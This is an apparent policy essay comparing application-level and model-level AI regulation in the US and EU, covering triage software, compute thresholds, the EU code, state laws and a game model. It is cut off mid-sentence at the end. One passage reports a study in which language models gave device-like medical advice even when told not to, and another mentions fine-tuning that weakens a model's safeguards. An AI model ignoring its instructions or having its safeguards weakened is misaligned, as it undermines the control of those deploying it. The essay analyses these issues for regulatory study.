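The FDA regulates a product as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The agency infers this intent from the product's label, its advertising and the circumstances of its sale. It may therefore regulate a triage assistant but not a chatbot built on the same general-purpose model.

Some medical software is exempt. Congress decided in 2016 that certain tools for supporting clinicians are not devices. The law sets four criteria, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) discuss. In outline, the software must:

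1. not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace;
2. work with medical information, such as a patient's record;
3. support a health professional's decision about a patient;
4. let the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The hypothetical triage assistant could meet the first three, since it reads text and makes proposals to a nurse. The fourth is harder to meet because a nurse with a full waiting room may have a minute for each patient, which is enough to read a label but perhaps not to examine the reasons for it. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated software for time-critical decisions as a device. Critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the guidance added conditions not in the statute.

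The FDA replaced that guidance on 6 January 2026. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that, under the new version, the agency will ease enforcement for some software that gives a clinician a single diagnosis or treatment. An urgency label is not quite a diagnosis or a treatment, so a cautious triage company would still ask the FDA before selling its software.

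The exemption does not cover software for patients. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's device policies still apply to device functions intended for patients or caregivers. If the triage company removed the nurse and sent the label straight to the patient's phone, it would lose the exemption even if the model stayed the same.

### Risk class and evidence

The next step is to put the device in Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) or Class III (high risk). Most Class I devices need no review before sale. The maker of a Class II device usually has to show that it is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, while the maker of a Class III device normally has to show directly that the device is safe and effective. A new type of device with low or moderate risk can take a separate route, in which the FDA sets conditions that later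 products of that type must also meet.

ContaCT, software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans and alerts a specialist, took this route in 2018. Its maker compared it with two neuroradiologists on 300 scans, and the FDA put it in Class II. Companies with similar software could then cite ContaCT as the existing device. One early decision by the regulator therefore largely determines how strict the standard is for later applicants.

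This can go wrong if the early evidence is thin. The Medical Republic's *AI health tools not actually tested on health outcomes* reports on a review of the 1,357 AI-based devices that the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only three had been tested for whether they improved patients' health. The reviewers blamed substantial equivalence, which lets gaps in evidence pass from each device to the next. A device can still be useful without such a test, and trials of health outcomes are slow and expensive. But the finding weakens the claim that sector regulators already have good yardsticks for AI, since the usual one in medicine is resemblance to older software.

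### What the FDA is considering for generative AI

Software testers usually run a representative sample of inputs and check the outputs. The FDA doubts this is practical for generative AI because the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large. Its August 2026 discussion paper therefore considers assessing a device in a way similar to how medical schools and licensing boards assess doctors. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency as saying it would evaluate "the final user-facing device", not just the foundation model.

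The assessment would first use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions and cases, to check the device's clinical knowledge and safety behaviour. The maker would then confirm the results under conditions closer to real care. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists the options for this second step, including tests on past patients' records, conversations with actors playing patients, and "shadow" deployment, in which the device runs alongside normal care without affecting it.

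Lenz expects it will be hard to decide how many cases are enough. For example, the invented hospital sees about 4,200 patients a month, of whom about 167 are emergencies. If the assistant mislabeled 17 of these emergencies in a month of shadow deployment, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 16%. A full year with 200 errors among 2,000 emergencies would narrow the range to between about 9% and 11%, but by then the model developer may have released a new version.

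The level of evidence would depend on where the device falls on the FDA's two scales, for independence and for harm. The scale for independence has four levels:

| Level of activity | What a triage assistant at this level might do |
|---|---|
| Non-directive | Summarise the patient's symptoms for the nurse |
| Action-directing | Propose an urgency label |
| Action-taking with supervision | Place patients in the queue while a nurse watches |
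| Fully autonomous | Send patients home by itself |

The scale for harm runs from limited to severe. The invented assistant would count as action-directing with severe consequences.

The consequences of that position are unclear. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA has not explained how the scales relate to the three existing classes, or how much evidence each combination would require. Lenz notes that a maker should set its pass mark before testing, based on what it designed the device to do, but that the FDA does not discuss how to do this for a product whose outputs vary and whose behaviour may keep changing. In Lenz's view, the FDA arguably should have addressed this more basic question first.

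The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This would help companies whose products change often, though early patients would bear more of the risk. Lenz notes that the agency has allowed for this trade in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

The FDA would keep responsibility with the device maker when a model is bought from another company. Applied Clinical Trials reports that a model developer's confidential file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to demonstrate safety independently. The agency asks whether contracts and technical controls could help device makers detect and respond to changes in a model. A large manufacturer might get a supplier to promise advance notice of each update, but a start-up buying the same service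 on standard terms probably could not.

None of this is binding yet, and FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as neither guidance nor a statement of what the agency expects from applicants. The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce welcomed the two scales but asked the FDA not to apply them to tools outside the legal definition of a device. Covington notes that key guidance took years to appear after the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices in general.

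### Utah's approach to prescribing

Utah has tried setting stringency more directly. In a state-approved pilot that began on 5 October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. As Becker's Hospital Review reported that month, a doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. Doctors then review prescriptions after they are issued, up to the 500th patient, and check a weekly sample from then on.

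This is similar to how a hospital supervises a new doctor. It also gives the regulator evidence of how the product performs on its actual task and patients, which no test of a general-purpose model could provide.

The number of prescriptions reviewed limits what the regulator can learn at each stage. If doctors find no harmful errors in the first 100, the regulator can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 3%. After 500 prescriptions with no harmful errors, that upper bound falls to about 0.6%. This may well be low enough for prescribing acne creams from a short list, but in emergency triage an error rate of 0.6% could delay treatment for many stroke patients.

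Weekly samples are better at catching common faults than rare ones. Suppose the system treats 200 patients a week, doctors check 20 of them, and 1 prescription in 100 is wrong. In about four weeks out of five, the sample would contain no errors. A sudden large change in the system's behaviour would be much easier to notice.

The pilot works because the use is narrow. Nolla proposed a specific medical purpose, so Utah could limit the drugs and name the condition.

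### Models that banks and car makers buy

Long before generative AI, banks had to manage the risks of models they bought from suppliers. In guidance from 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told banks to manage these risks much as they would those of their own models. If a supplier refuses to reveal how its model works, the bank should ask for the supplier's test results, check the model against its own customers' outcomes, and plan for what to do if the supplier withdraws it.

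The regulators were thinking of models with a defined output, such as the probability that a borrower will default. A bank can compare that probability with the share of borrowers who later default. For an assistant that drafts letters, summarises accounts and answers questions from staff, the bank can make an equivalent check only by testing each task separately. Even so, the bank cannot excuse a bad lending decision by blaming its supplier.

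US vehicle regulation works in a similar way. The manufacturer certifies that the finished vehicle meets federal safety standards, and must recall it for a safety defect even if another company supplied the faulty part. A car maker that built a general-purpose model into its steering system would be responsible for the steering's safety. The federal standards specify how the vehicle must perform and contain no separate test for a language model.

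Both arrangements give the company closest to the customer a reason to choose suppliers carefully. They work best when that company can inspect the component or has enough buying power to demand improvements. Many application developers can do neither, which is one reason Laufer and colleagues think a rule that covers only applications can backfire.

### Colorado's AI law

Colorado passed the first broad US law on high-risk AI in 2024, but it never took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a narrower replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*. The new law drops the impact assessments and risk management programmes that the old one would have required, as Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* shows.

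The new law covers software that "materially influences" a decision about someone's access to things such as a loan, a job, a home or health care. A company using such software must tell people in advance and explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days. On request, it must offer a human review where that is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, and may not simply default to the software's answer. The software's developer must describe its intended uses, its known limitations and, as far as the developer knows, the types of data used to train it. The developer must also give notice of important updates. In the terms used earlier, the law combines required disclosures with a required process, and it sets no maximum error rate.

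How the law treats a general-purpose model depends on what its developer knows and advertises. If a software company builds a loan-scoring product on such a model and sells it to a bank, the law treats the software company as a developer and the bank as a deployer. The model developer also counts as a developer if it markets or documents its model for use in lending decisions, but not if the software company built the model into the product without the model developer's actual knowledge. This protects model developers from responsibility for uses they don't know about, but it also gives them a reason not to find out how their models are used.

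The law does stop companies from passing on one kind of liability by contract. If a loan decision breaks the state's anti-discrimination law, courts assign the developer and the deployer each their share of the fault. A contract that makes one company pay for discrimination caused by the other is void, with an exception for developers whose customers used the product in ways the developers never intended.

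California's rules, which also apply from 1 January 2027, are narrower. They cover software only when it substantially replaces human decision-making (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). They don't cover the bank's software if a loan officer understands the score, considers the other evidence and has the power to decide differently. Colorado's rules could still cover the same software, because its output only has to influence the decision.

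Neither state's law would give the triage patients much protection. Colorado exempts medical devices under FDA oversight from most of its law, along with most health providers covered by the federal health privacy law and the companies that provide services to them. The providers must still give patients a general notice that they use advanced technology. If the triage assistant qualified for the federal exemption for clinician support, it could therefore avoid both FDA oversight and most of Colorado's requirements. Each exemption makes sense on its own, since health care already has many rules, but those rules would do little to limit how often the assistant may miss an emergency.

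The law's details were still unsettled in late 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a legal challenge by xAI could delay the law. The attorney general, who alone can enforce the disclosure duties and consumer rights, published draft rules on 6 October and must adopt final ones by 1 January. Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the law's starting date.

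### When nobody declares a medical purpose

Every regulator discussed so far can act only after someone has chosen a use for the AI. A person who asks a general assistant "my chest hurts, should I wait until morning?" has chosen a medical use without telling any regulator. There may be no application developer, and the company that trained the model may state that it offers no medical advice.

When the FDA had authorised no language model for clinical decision support, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether two popular models would give answers resembling the output of a regulated medical device in a range of simulated clinical scenarios. Both readily did. According to Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, they did so even when the researchers instructed them not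 to, and most often in emergencies.

The study covered two models that developers have since replaced, and it measured the kind of answer they gave, not whether patients came to harm. It also does not show that the models were illegal devices, because their legal status depends on what the maker intends. But it shows that an instruction may not keep a model within its declared purpose. If so, the declared purpose, which US device law relies on heavily, is a poor guide to what people will use the model for.

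People are using these systems for health. ECRI, a non-profit patient safety organisation, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first among health technology hazards for 2026. EMARKETER's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots* reports ECRI's warning that widely available chatbots are neither designed nor regulated for health care. ChatGPT Health's poor results on true emergencies suggest that the hazard extends to assistants labelled for health.

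A legislature can exclude general assistants on purpose, as Colorado's did. Its law does not cover technology that answers consumers' questions in ordinary language, as long as nobody markets, configures or intends it for the decisions the law regulates and its usage policy prohibits that use. A developer would probably keep this protection even if users ignored the policy, but a bank that configured a chatbot to judge loan applications would lose it.

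This is a serious gap in the use-based view, and it affects more people than a gap in hospital software would. If a general assistant had 100 million weekly users and 5% of them asked a health question each week, that would be 5 million people, the same number that 5,000 hospitals the size of the invented one would see. The developer might still consider health a minor use. The EU AI Act has a similar problem because it ties many of its strictest duties to intended purpose.

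### How regulators could close the gap

Regulators could judge a product by how the company designs and promotes it rather than by its disclaimer. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that ChatGPT Health is already a medical device because its intended use includes diagnosing symptoms and referring people to care. OpenAI said at launch that the service was not for diagnosis or treatment. Martin and Peile have the stronger argument for a product with "Health" in its name, since people will predictably ask it about their symptoms. But their case would be weaker if OpenAI moved the same feature back into ordinary ChatGPT and dropped the name, even though patients would receive the same advice.

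A legislature could widen the definition of intended use to include any use that a developer knows about or should reasonably expect. The developer of a popular assistant should expect questions about chest pain, for example. This definition would be hard to limit, because developers can also expect questions about law, money, electrical wiring and wild mushrooms. If each expected use brought in another regulator, the developer would face dozens of standards for one product, the outcome that supporters of use-based rules hoped to avoid.

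A narrower rule would base duties on actual use. A developer could estimate how many people ask its assistant for medical advice, and medical duties could begin above a set number. A small company with a recipe assistant would then not take on medical duties because of an occasional question about food poisoning. The developer would have to analyse conversations to produce the estimate, which raises privacy problems. It would also have a reason to undercount, so an outside auditor could check a sample.

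Some states have instead written laws for a particular kind of conversation. In 2025, Illinois prohibited companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. A company can still say that its assistant only chats. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, avoids this problem by defining them partly by what they can do. A system may qualify if it can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, even if nobody sells it as a companion. Its operator must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Colorado is also preparing rules under its own chatbot law, and in October EPIC, a privacy group, and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules.

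A medical version of California's approach might require any assistant that can give triage advice to recognise likely emergencies and tell the user to seek help at once. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that a model lacks the context to judge a request is weaker here, because a person with chest pain wants the assistant to know about it, whereas a phisher hides the purpose of an email. Harder cases arise when people leave out a symptom because they do not realise it matters.

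Such a rule would still regulate a use of AI, but in practice the company that trained the model would have to meet it across a product that people also use for many other purposes.

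## The view that standards belong on the general-purpose model

Supporters of model-level standards think regulators should start with the company that trains the model, because some dangers exist before anyone has built an application, and at that stage only the model developer can do anything about them. They accept that a mistake in a hospital matters more than one in a recipe.

### Why start with the model

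A model gets most of its dangerous abilities from training. If it can guide a novice through making a pathogen, it can do so in a tutoring app, a triage assistant or the developer's own chatbot.

A fault in the model also affects every product built on it. Suppose 500 hospitals like the invented one use assistants built on the same model, and a new version raises the share of emergencies labelled non-urgent from 10% to 11%. Each hospital gets 20 more errors a year. Its nurses catch 16 of them, so 4 more emergency patients wait. No hospital could tell a change that small from chance, but it adds up to 2,000 more patients waiting each year across all 500. Anyone who pooled the hospitals' figures would notice the change, and the model developer could fix the fault once for all of them.

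A regulator would also have far fewer companies to supervise, and could get to know each of them well. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code for the most capable models assumed it would cover 5 to 15 companies. By contrast, Williams and colleagues report that more than 18,000 organisations were using a single Microsoft service for building on OpenAI's models by late 2023.

### From the 2023 proposal to the present one

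*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) was the first full statement of this view. Its 24 contributors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They defined a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose a severe threat to public safety. They chose "could" because many of the precautions they proposed have to begin before anyone knows what the model can do.

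Supporters of this view see three problems. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and the developer may miss them. Once a model is in wide use, it is hard to stop people from misusing it. Models can also spread quickly, which lets people get around safeguards. A medical regulator that inspects a finished triage product acts too late to prevent any of these problems.

Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted a process for writing and updating standards, reporting duties that would let regulators see what developers were doing, and a way to enforce the standards, possibly through licences. At a minimum, a developer would test its model for dangerous abilities and for how well people can control it. It would also bring in outside experts, use the results to decide whether and how to release the model, and repeat the assessment when new information emerged. They expected frontier models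 to need stricter standards later, such as avoiding large jumps in ability from one generation to the next. But they said it was unclear where to draw the line for "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", so their standards describe how to make a release decision but don't specify which results should stop a release.

Anderljung and colleagues also left narrow models, even dangerous ones, to other rules. Researchers asked a drug-discovery system for toxic molecules and got more than 40,000 candidates, some of them known chemical weapons. Anderljung's group thought more targeted regulation might suit such systems better, because the harm is foreseeable from what the system is built to do. They agreed with supporters of use-based rules on this point.

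In 2023 they judged that no model in use yet appeared to have abilities this dangerous. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks that is no longer true. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains that Anthropic had supported transparency laws while the risks were uncertain. He now wants binding rules, mainly because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity. He would regulate models like aircraft, with compulsory tests and government power to block releases.

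Amodei takes nearly the opposite view of "downstream applications", where he worries more that regulation will slow progress than that it will miss important risks. His main example is the approval of new drugs, which AI may help discover much faster. He does not discuss software that triages patients, and his argument applies poorly to it, because regulators still test a drug that AI helped discover, while a triage assistant's errors reach patients directly.

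### What a compute threshold triggers

Rules for models must specify which models they cover. Most do this by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer can estimate this number before training starts, when there is no model to test yet.

| Training compute | Law | Main duties above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
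| 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | EU AI Act | Document the model and comply with copyright law |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | EU AI Act | Also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Publish safety information and report serious incidents, with the main duties limited to companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue |

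These numbers only determine what a developer has to do, and they don't measure how safe a model is. A model just above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP may be harmless, and its developer can still sell it. In the EU, crossing the threshold creates only a presumption that the model poses systemic risk, which the developer can contest. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

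### The EU code lets companies write their own limits

The AI Act requires developers above the higher threshold to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it does not specify how much risk may remain. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out the steps. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, companies have an incentive to sign because regulators will presume that a company following the code complies with the Act. Meta refused to sign, so it must show compliance another way.

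A company that follows the code must always consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others. It estimates how likely and severe each risk is and compares the estimate with its risk acceptance criteria. If a risk is too high, the company adds safeguards and assesses the model again. It must complete this process at least once before putting the model on the EU market.

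Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the company writes its own acceptance criteria and must describe and justify them. The criteria must include a series of "systemic risk tiers", and the company must outline the safeguards that each tier would require. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. CSET adds that the tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do.

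A hypothetical company's first tier for biological weapons might be a model that can explain published methods, its second a model that helps a biology graduate complete steps they would otherwise fail, and its third a model that can guide a novice from start to finish. It might vet its customers at the second tier and withhold the model at the third. A competitor could sell a second-tier model to anyone if it had an argument for doing so. The code therefore requires each company to have a level of safety but doesn't set a common one.

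The code is still an improvement because it makes companies set acceptable risk thresholds in advance. CSET reports that these were almost universally undefined at the time. But a company may later update its framework if it records what it changed and why, so it could loosen a criterion between models. The framework must also be state of the art, which may push the weakest companies towards the best. Outsiders will find compliance hard to check, because companies only have to publish summaries in limited circumstances.

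Missed strokes are not among the four compulsory risks. The fault that affected 500 hospitals might count as a systemic risk to public health, and the code lists tendencies such as making things up among the factors companies should consider. But the company would be the first to judge whether the fault counts, probably without the hospitals' figures.

### California, New York and Congress

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk by its size, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It does not set how likely an incident has to be before a developer must hold a model back, so each company decides that part of the risk threshold itself.

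If a developer breaks its own framework, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This makes the published promises enforceable, but it also gives developers a reason to make them vague. A violation is much easier to prove when a company has promised to withhold any model scoring above 20% on a particular test than when it has promised to "take appropriate measures."

New York's RAISE Act nearly went further. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Unreasonable" is vague, but developers would not have defined it themselves. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislative leaders on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to California's. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and will give developers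 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Amodei describes both acts, along with Illinois's SB 315, as transparency legislation, which is fair because all three let companies set their own safety levels.

Federal politicians have tried several times to override state laws like these. In June 2026 two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft bill that would override them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the draft covered state laws on AI development, which would presumably include SB 53 and RAISE. In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face an audit every six months. House Democrats rejected the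 draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

Senate negotiators went further in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. This could be a good trade for supporters of model-level standards, since neither state can stop a release under its current act, but it would be a bad one if the state duties disappeared and the federal government didn't use its power.

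Congress has passed neither draft. Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to remain after that, even though a federal standard has become possible.

### Amodei's proposal for a federal law

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the whole industry. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the first three in more detail. A company would assess the risks whenever it began training a frontier model or using one internally. A government agency, or organisations it licenses, would test the model. Evaluators with roughly the same access as an employee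 would check the company's safety practices.

The government could also block a model that posed an "unacceptable risk to the public". In June Amodei had asked for this power over deployment. He now wants it to cover training and internal use too, because a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company has access to it. For example, a company might use a new model to build its successor. Companies would therefore have to wait before using a significantly more capable model for such work. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait.

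This proposal would take the final decision away from the company, which neither the EU code nor the state laws do in setting acceptance criteria. It still does not fix a level of safety. Amodei asks for a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary decisions, but not for a figure that the process would apply. The comparison with aircraft is incomplete here. Aviation regulators already have a numerical limit to judge a design against, and an AI regulator would have to write one first. (The 14 days are a fixed number, but they limit speed, not risk.)

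Amodei thinks voluntary measures can't be a complete solution, because one careless company is enough to put the public at risk. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he also wants any federal law to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. That would rule out most of what the two congressional drafts proposed to do to state law. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his ideas have met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that the Trump administration would veto any regulation Congress enacted. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since a large company can host resident evaluators more easily than a new competitor can.

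### Broad principles or specific rules

Standard-setters must decide how precisely to word a standard. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with rules, such as a requirement to test for dangerous capabilities using a set protocol. Rules make clear what developers must do and are cheap to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit cases where the regulator does not know which precaution works best, though they cost more to enforce and leave companies unsure what to do.

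A single law can be more detailed about some requirements than others. A regulator might specify in some detail how model weights must be secured, while requiring only "adequate" protection against loss of control, for which there is no established method yet.

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, having regulators and third parties closely monitor how companies apply them, and urgently building regulators' expertise. They say the requirements should probably become more specific over time. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, and that many safety practices are new. They also assume that developers are best placed to improve those practices but have incentives that differ from the public interest. Finally, they assume that regulators know too little to write detailed rules but can judge whether a company's approach is adequate,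 and that frontier developers can cope with some legal uncertainty. Anyone who rejects these assumptions has reason to prefer more rules.

The recommendations only work together. If a company interprets a broad principle and nobody competent checks its interpretation, the company is regulating itself. California and New York have come close to this, because no official has to approve a developer's framework. The EU has given its AI Office the job of checking, but the code's drafters warned in 2025 that the office's safety unit needed to grow to 100 people.

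Most of the assumptions do not hold for the triage assistant. Doctors understand strokes well, the FDA has decades of experience with medical devices, and a start-up with ten employees cannot easily cope with legal uncertainty. The reasoning that supports principles for the model therefore supports more specific rules for the application.

### Compute is a poor measure of danger

Critics of compute thresholds say the amount of training is a poor guide to the harm a model can do. Developers can make a model more capable without training it from scratch, for example by teaching it to use a web browser or having it choose among several draft answers. Williams and colleagues cite research in which most such techniques improved test results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Many were worth more than a twentyfold increase, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1%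 as much as the original training. With a fivefold gain, a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, well below the EU's higher threshold, could perform on those tests like one trained with 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is above it.

The threshold can also cover too many models. The code's drafters warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP within a few years, most of them far from the most advanced. Raising the threshold would exempt these models, but it would also exempt more of the enhanced ones, so no single number solves both problems.

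Supporters of thresholds mostly concede this. Anderljung and colleagues, like Koessler and colleagues, proposed compute only as a first filter, and noted that better data and algorithms can also produce leading performance. The code's drafters want the Commission to update the threshold, give developers a quick way to contest it and consider measures of capability. That is a good answer as long as the threshold is used only to choose which models regulators look at, and legislators don't treat every model below it as safe.

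### Regulating the company instead

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that frontier AI rules should apply to the company as a whole. The law would cover a developer based on a feature of its business, such as how much it spends on AI research and development. A company near a compute threshold could not then escape the rules by training its next model with slightly less compute. Small developers would stay outside the rules even if computing became cheap enough for them to cross the threshold.

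The argument is strongest for risks that do not belong to any one model. Thieves who break into a developer's network may take several models at once. A company may also combine models or use an unreleased one for its own research, and testing each model before its public release would miss both.

But a spending trigger could also cover the wrong companies, such as one that spends billions on recommending videos, and miss a small company that has found a cheap way to train a dangerous model. Regulators would still need to test individual models, because a well-run company can build a dangerous model without knowing it.

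Existing rules combine the two approaches. SB 53 uses a compute threshold for the model and a revenue threshold for the company, and makes large developers report on risks from internal use. The EU code requires one framework for the company and a separate report for each model. Under Amodei's proposal, resident evaluators would inspect the company and outside testers would examine its models. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which companies the law should cover. Revenue or spending is probably a useful second filter, as long as a regulator can add a small company whose model turns out to be unusually capable.

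### When another company modifies the model

Even if a model developer meets every standard, a customer can later undo that work. Williams and colleagues study this problem for anyone who modifies another company's model, by fine-tuning it or by building software around it that changes how it works. This includes a triage company that fine-tunes a model on nurses' past decisions, but not a company that uses the model unchanged.

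A modification can raise risk by weakening a model's safeguards or by making the model more capable. Verified cases of real harm were "surprisingly scarce" when Williams and colleagues wrote, perhaps because injuries are hard to trace to a modification. They therefore rely largely on laboratory results. They compare three responses to the risk.

A government could directly regulate the companies that modify general-purpose models. Regulators could then act against dangerous modifications themselves, and well-meaning companies would know what was required of them. But there are thousands of these companies, many of them small. Some would leave the market and others would ignore the law. Even a company willing to comply may lack the model access it needs to find problems.

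A government could instead **make model developers guard against modifications**. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers could vet customers, monitor fine-tuning and limit how much each customer can do, for instance to 10% of the original training compute. Developers could also leave a margin in their own tests, which Williams and colleagues call a buffer. Suppose, for example, that a developer's limit is a model that completes 20% of the tasks in a weapons test. If fine-tuning could add 8 percentage points, the developer should release the model only if it scores 12% or less.

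Many developers already do some of this, and the approach keeps the number of regulated companies small. But the regulator may have no power over the company that made the dangerous change. A developer could even set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the law forbids the parent to do. Strict duties might also lead developers to ban useful modifications or monitor their customers too closely. Many of the measures are impractical once a developer has published the model's weights.

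The third response is to clarify how negligence law applies or publish voluntary guidance, without adding new regulation. Guidance is quick to issue and needs no legislation, but companies can ignore it. Negligence law can deal with dangers that nobody foresaw, but it develops slowly, and an injured person may struggle to prove which company was careless.

Williams and colleagues recommend combining these responses in a particular order:

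1. Issue voluntary guidance for both model developers and the companies that modify their models.
2. When regulating model developers, require them to work out which modifications would raise risk to an unacceptable level, and to guard against these where feasible.
3. Monitor the companies that modify models, and impose duties on them only if enough harm occurs despite the first two steps.

They expect the second step to be necessary, and think a small group of modifiers may eventually need duties as well. They sketch a test to identify this group. The original model must itself be regulated. The company modifying it must either have knowingly altered its safeguards in a significant way or have some other reason to believe that the modification could create unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the model developer or a large gain in ability at dangerous tasks. A company that met the test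 would register with the authorities and show that its version was still safe enough, perhaps by confining it to a restricted environment.

The triage company would probably have no obligations under this test. It did not intend to change the model's safeguards, and training on nurses' decisions about chest pain does not make a model better at building weapons. If the fine-tuning had weakened the model's refusal to discuss weapons, the rules would apply to the company only once it had reason to suspect this. A company that never checks might never have reason to suspect it, so the test works best when the model developer tells its customers which modifications are risky.

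Waiting for evidence of harm makes sense where harms are frequent and limited, because a regulator can learn from early cases and tighten the rules. It makes much less sense for a biological weapon, where the first case could be a catastrophe. The order is also weakest for models with published weights, because the second step depends on controls that their developers no longer have. Before a highly capable model of this kind is released, a regulator would need to have duties ready for anyone who modifies it.

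## The view that both layers need minimum standards together

Under both of the main views, a regulator has to decide which company a standard should bind. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari point out that a rule for one company also changes how the other behaves. If the rule covers only the application and is too weak, the final product can end up less safe than with no rule, which they call backfiring.

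The triage assistant shows how this could happen, again with invented figures. With no rule, nurses catch 160 of the model's 200 errors a year, so 40 emergency patients wait. A regulator then tells the application developer that no more than 48 patients a year may wait. The product already does better than this, but the model developer now knows that another company must fix whatever it leaves undone. It cuts its spending on medical safety, and the model's errors double to 400. The application developer adds checks that raise the share of errors caught from 80% to 88%. This meets the regulator's limit, but 48 patients now wait instead of 40.

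In an article for Fast Company Middle East, Laufer compares setting standards only for applications to a food safety law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but puts no duties on their suppliers. The suppliers might relax their own checks because every restaurant has to do a final inspection.

### How the game works

Laufer and colleagues study the problem with a game in the mathematical sense, in which each player chooses whatever earns it the most. It has four steps:

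1. The regulator announces a safety floor for the model, θ<sub>G</sub>, and one for the final product, θ<sub>D</sub>. The second binds the application developer.
2. The model developer invests in safety, which brings the model to level β<sub>0</sub>, or leaves the market.
3. The application developer raises safety from β<sub>0</sub> to a final level β<sub>1</sub>, or leaves the market. It cannot go below β<sub>0</sub>.
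4. The product earns revenue. The model developer receives a share δ and the application developer receives the rest, 1 − δ.

If either company leaves, both earn nothing.

In the simplest version, safety is the only thing the companies invest in. Buyers pay r for each unit of final safety. Each company's cost rises with the square of its own effort, so doubling the effort quadruples the cost. The two profits are

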